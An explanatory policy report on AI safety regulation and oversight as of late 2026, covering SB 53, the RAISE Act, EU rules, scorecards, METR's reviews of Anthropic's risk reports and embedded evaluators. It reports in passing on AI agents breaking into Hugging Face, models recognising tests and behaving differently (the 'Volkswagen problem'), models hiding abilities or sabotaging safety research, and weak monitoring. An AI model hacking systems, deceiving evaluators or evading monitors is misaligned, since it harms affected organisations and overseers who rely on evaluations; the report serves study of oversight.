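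| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Duty to reduce risk | Only what the developer's framework promises | Only what the developer's framework promises | Yes, for systemic risks |

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect a developer. But the EU's rules mainly cover models that developers put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. California's and New York's laws at least require developers to tell the state about the catastrophic risks they find from internal use.

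### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, California had not announced any fines under SB 53, and the European Commission appears not to have announced any for breaches of the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission had been able to impose these fines for only four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

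OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures and expert judgement.

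The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

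The dispute shows one difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should treat frameworks the same way. If courts don't, developers benefit from writing unclear rules. If OpenAI's interpretation was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exception might excuse its claim to have complied, but not its failure to apply the safeguards.

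Officials have relied more visibly on older laws. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In the suit it filed that November, California alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

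### Federal efforts to override the state laws

President Trump's administration wants a light national standard instead of separate state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

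An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress could override state laws directly, which is called pre-emption. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to do so. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described pre-emption as a possibility. Neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

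Both states will let a developer follow federal rules on incident reports instead of state rules if state officials decide that the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. These provisions cover only incident reports, so a federal law that pre-empted the rest of SB 53 without replacing it would let companies treat their frameworks as voluntary again.

The states have made some progress towards setting a national standard themselves. OpenAI has endorsed their approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. This makes sense for a framework, since testing a model differently for each state would be expensive and hard to explain.

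### What the laws require of "safe", "interpretable" and "verifiable"

SB 53 mainly requires developers to be open about their safety plans. A developer could publish a framework that accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, follow it exactly and describe it truthfully without breaking this law. The legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that its aim was transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have been a real safety requirement, but the state removed it before it took effect. The EU requires developers to reduce risk, although the Code lets them propose what level is acceptable.

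SB 53 doesn't mention interpretability. Anthropic could stop all its interpretability research without breaking the law, unless it had promised that research in its framework. But the company could violate the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk if it used an interpretability tool as evidence that a model had no dangerous hidden goals and knowingly exaggerated what the tool could detect.

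The word "verifiable" appears in SB 53 in an instruction to a state agency that reviews the law's definitions each year. The agency must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. The law doesn't require anyone to prove anything about a model's behaviour. It can make some claims about developers easier to check, because the public can compare a developer's safety framework with its report on each new model, and employees can report differences between them, although the developer writes both documents.

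*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, is more optimistic. It describes the law as letting companies design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. That description of the government's power is generous, since the state mostly receives summaries that the companies prepare. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas under his general powers, but he accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The Carnegie report does recommend that California strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

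### Whether the laws reward weak frameworks

The more tests a developer promises, the more ways it can break its promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. California has taken a similar approach to privacy since 2004, requiring commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Many companies responded with long, permissive policies that few people read and that are hard to violate.

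Small fines give developers less reason to weaken their safety frameworks to avoid penalties. A company with billions in quarterly revenue is unlikely to rewrite its whole safety programme to avoid a $1 million fine, especially if customers and recruits prefer a detailed framework. But small fines also make the law less effective at enforcing a strict framework. If legislators raised the fines without setting minimum standards, developers would have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make weaker ones.

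The EU's approach is better because a developer can't avoid addressing the main risks by leaving them out of its framework. A company that signed the Code already has to do much of this work for any model it sells in Europe, so copying it into an American framework would add little work. It would add legal exposure, though, and Anthropic's separate compliance document shows that companies can keep some commitments outside the framework that a state enforces. The Code also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company that sets a high level can satisfy many procedural requirements and still release a dangerous model. The Commission would then have to challenge that decision, which it has little experience of doing.

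AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the tests it specified in 2023 soon went out of date. But legislators could set minimum standards without writing particular tests into a statute. Seven weeks after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require the new state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year.

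California legislators proposed stronger laws on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and the more aggressive SB 27. SB 27 would restrict how much computing power developers use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for that research. It could also limit how fast AI capabilities advance. The government would set these limits and change them over time, so a developer could no longer avoid a strict rule by leaving it out of its framework.

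## Outside audits and scorecards

Under these laws, developers still write most of the documents that show whether they kept their promises. Some outsiders grade developers using what the developers publish. Others review confidential material that a developer agrees to show them, and since October 2026 a small team of outside evaluators has worked inside Anthropic's offices. Outsiders with more access can test more claims, but they depend more on the company's permission.

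### Claims that outsiders can check

In 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an influential report arguing that companies' ethical principles weren't enough because outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies followed them. The report urged developers to make claims that could be verified. For example, a company could replace "We respect users' privacy" with "No employee can open a customer's conversation without leaving an entry in a log." The report proposed ten ways to produce evidence for such claims, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and a shared record of AI incidents.

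Brundage later left OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for independent audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. AVERI's proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. This matters because a company whose chatbot passes every test could still have security too weak to stop someone from stealing its next model.

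The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at level 4 they check continuously and thoroughly enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. AVERI recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The levels rate the audit, not the company, so auditors could conclude from a level 4 audit that a developer is dangerous.

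Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the risk of deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A developer could similarly give evaluators a more cautious model than its customers get, and some models can recognize a test without the developer's help. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the model the developer supplies would struggle to detect either problem.

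No U.S. law yet in force requires such audits, though Illinois will require them from 2028. Until then, pressure for audits would have to come from business customers and insurers, who could refuse to deal with unaudited developers.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using 37 indicators. The institute drew its evidence from public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

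| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Governance grade, summer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

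OpenAI's fall is less significant than it looks, because it missed the 2.3 points needed for a C+ by only 0.02. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step (0.3 points) higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.3 ÷ 7 = 0.04, and it would have kept its C+. The institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, so some of the changes may reflect new questions instead of new behaviour.

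Anthropic kept its C+ even though it abandoned its general stopping rule between the two editions. The reviewers did criticize Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, was the weakest domain, with no company scoring above a D+.

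The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's work with external testers. Weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The grade may have been fair on the evidence available in June, but readers who looked it up in August saw a grade that did not account for the break-in.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs those decisions. In ratings published in July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind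 had scored higher in October 2024.

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second on both scorecards, but a C+ on one sounds much better than 35% on the other. The ranking is therefore probably more informative than the grades, which depend heavily on what the graders consider good enough.

### How a mission becomes a grade

The index's "company structure and mandate" indicator covers a developer's mission and legal form. It belongs to the governance domain, whose other three indicators are about whistleblowing. For each edition, the institute prepares a sheet with a short entry on each company.

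In the Future of Life Institute's sheet for winter 2025, Anthropic's entry quotes its public benefit purpose and describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's entry identifies the company only as for-profit and part of Google. The sheet contains no scores. Reviewers read it alongside the evidence on whistleblowing and give one overall grade for governance.

If the reviewers weighted everything equally, structure and mandate would make up a quarter of one of the six domains, or 1/24 of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on this indicator would then gain 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17 points overall, about half a grade step, so adopting a noble mission can't raise its score much.

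These sheets can also mislead the reviewers who rely on them. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 sheet listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, a year after xAI had dropped that status. It added that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, a legal constraint that no longer applied to xAI. The institute corrected this in the next edition. The summer 2025 sheet also mentions OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, but omits that outsiders have no way to invoke it.

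### What is lost when only disclosure counts

Like the study of the White House commitments, the index can penalize a company for keeping good security secret. It can also reward a company for publishing a security policy that its engineers routinely ignore. But grading disclosure encourages companies to publish more, which helps everyone else check them.

In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices. Reviewers can see such a gap only where a leak, a lawsuit or an accident has exposed it. A company that hides its failures well therefore tends to look better than one that reports them.

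The institute is also an advocacy group, and two of its 37 indicators reward cooperation with it: whether a company answers the institute's survey, and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still be careful.

On the other hand, the companies don't pay for the index and can't block it, so the institute was free to give xAI an F. But an F has no required consequences. Customers may also not know how to use the grades, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

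### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using material the public can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes.

The argument has eight claims. Several of them support one of three broader points: the models probably can't do much harm in secret, they are probably not severely misaligned, and Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that was. These points are meant to back one another up, so that if a model is misaligned, the safeguards might still catch it. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

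Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. They could therefore judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but could not independently check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

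Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement with the "low" rating is little evidence about future models because it rests mainly on the current model's limited capabilities. If Anthropic's next model were much better at acting in secret and nothing else changed, that argument would no longer apply. The rating would then depend on evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found much less convincing.

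The withheld examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But people who read only the public report got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and they would not have known this without the review.

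METR was more critical of an earlier report. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published the original review with an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. By August, according to the same blog post, Anthropic rated the risk "low". The company seems to have made its claim more cautious, possibly because of METR. The visible result of the critical review was therefore a better-worded report, which is useful but much less significant than delaying a model.

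Other METR evaluations have relied even more on the company. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It received no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

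### Evaluators inside the company

That same month, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether a developer followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

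Anthropic began giving such access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had it, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

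The first results show that a company without a veto can still hide much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

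On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's opinion has no automatic effect, because Anthropic's executives normally decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

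*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She considers METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fairly close to this ideal, though METR didn't publish its prompts or code. The heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic fell much further short.

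Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the two have a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture has a larger interest in Anthropic's reputation than METR does.

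Other developers have made looser promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with external auditors or evaluators. A two-week test would arguably fulfill that pledge. From February to March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a METR pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants could leave without a public announcement. This may have made it easier to recruit companies, but it would also have let a company withdraw quietly if it expected a bad result.

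Gyges (2026) makes the strongest criticism of Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders invested in Anthropic. He admits he can't prove anyone intended the money for METR.

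These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing Anthropic. But METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's risk reports didn't justify the confidence of their conclusions, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company.

Even a small team can detect widespread carelessness, provided that it chooses the sample and can trust the records, but it would probably miss a rare breach. Suppose Anthropic broke its safety rules in 5% of the decisions they covered. If METR's team picked 60 of those decisions at random and examined each one thoroughly, it would have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one breach. If only one of 5,000 decisions broke the rules, the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including it, even though a single reckless decision could matter more than all the others.

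Gyges considers the lack of legal authority his least important objection, but it may be the hardest to fix. The law requires a bank to admit its supervisors, and they can order it to change what it does. METR can't force Anthropic to let it in or to change anything, and Anthropic could end its access after an unwelcome report. That would attract attention, which gives METR some protection, but METR would no longer be able to see inside the company.

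### What financial auditing suggests

Investors faced a similar problem long before AI, because a company's managers know much more about its accounts than its shareholders do. Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants check their financial statements.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who controls publication | After a bad result |
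| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and survey answers | The institute | The institute | Bad publicity |
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | METR's funders | Anthropic could veto or redact | Nothing required |
| METR's embedded team | Internal tools and data | METR's funders, with workspace from Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | Nothing required |
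| Audit of a listed company | Accounts, contracts and bank confirmations | The audited company | The law requires publication | Possible loss of financing, investigation or delisting |

Financial auditors have more power than METR but a worse conflict of interest, because the companies they check pay them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Even so, the board reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, though it chooses some audits because they look risky.

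Auditors can also fail by accepting a company's documents too readily. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years, relying for part of that time on papers from an intermediary instead of checking with the bank that supposedly held the money. METR's October review was similarly limited because it relied entirely on a report that Anthropic wrote. Evaluators inside the company can look at the underlying records, which is the best argument for having them there.

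An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing auditors' incentives can make audits more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the result doesn't show how much depended on who paid. METR refuses developers' money, but Anthropic chose METR, and no one outside the company assigns evaluators or rechecks their work.

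Even with better incentives, AI evaluators would lack standards as detailed as the accounting rules financial auditors use. An auditor who finds that a company counted next year's sales as this year's revenue can point to the rule it broke. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are still too general to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should focus on producing evidence that could be used to write such standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor could certify that Anthropic ran every test it described, but not that passing those tests makes a model safe.
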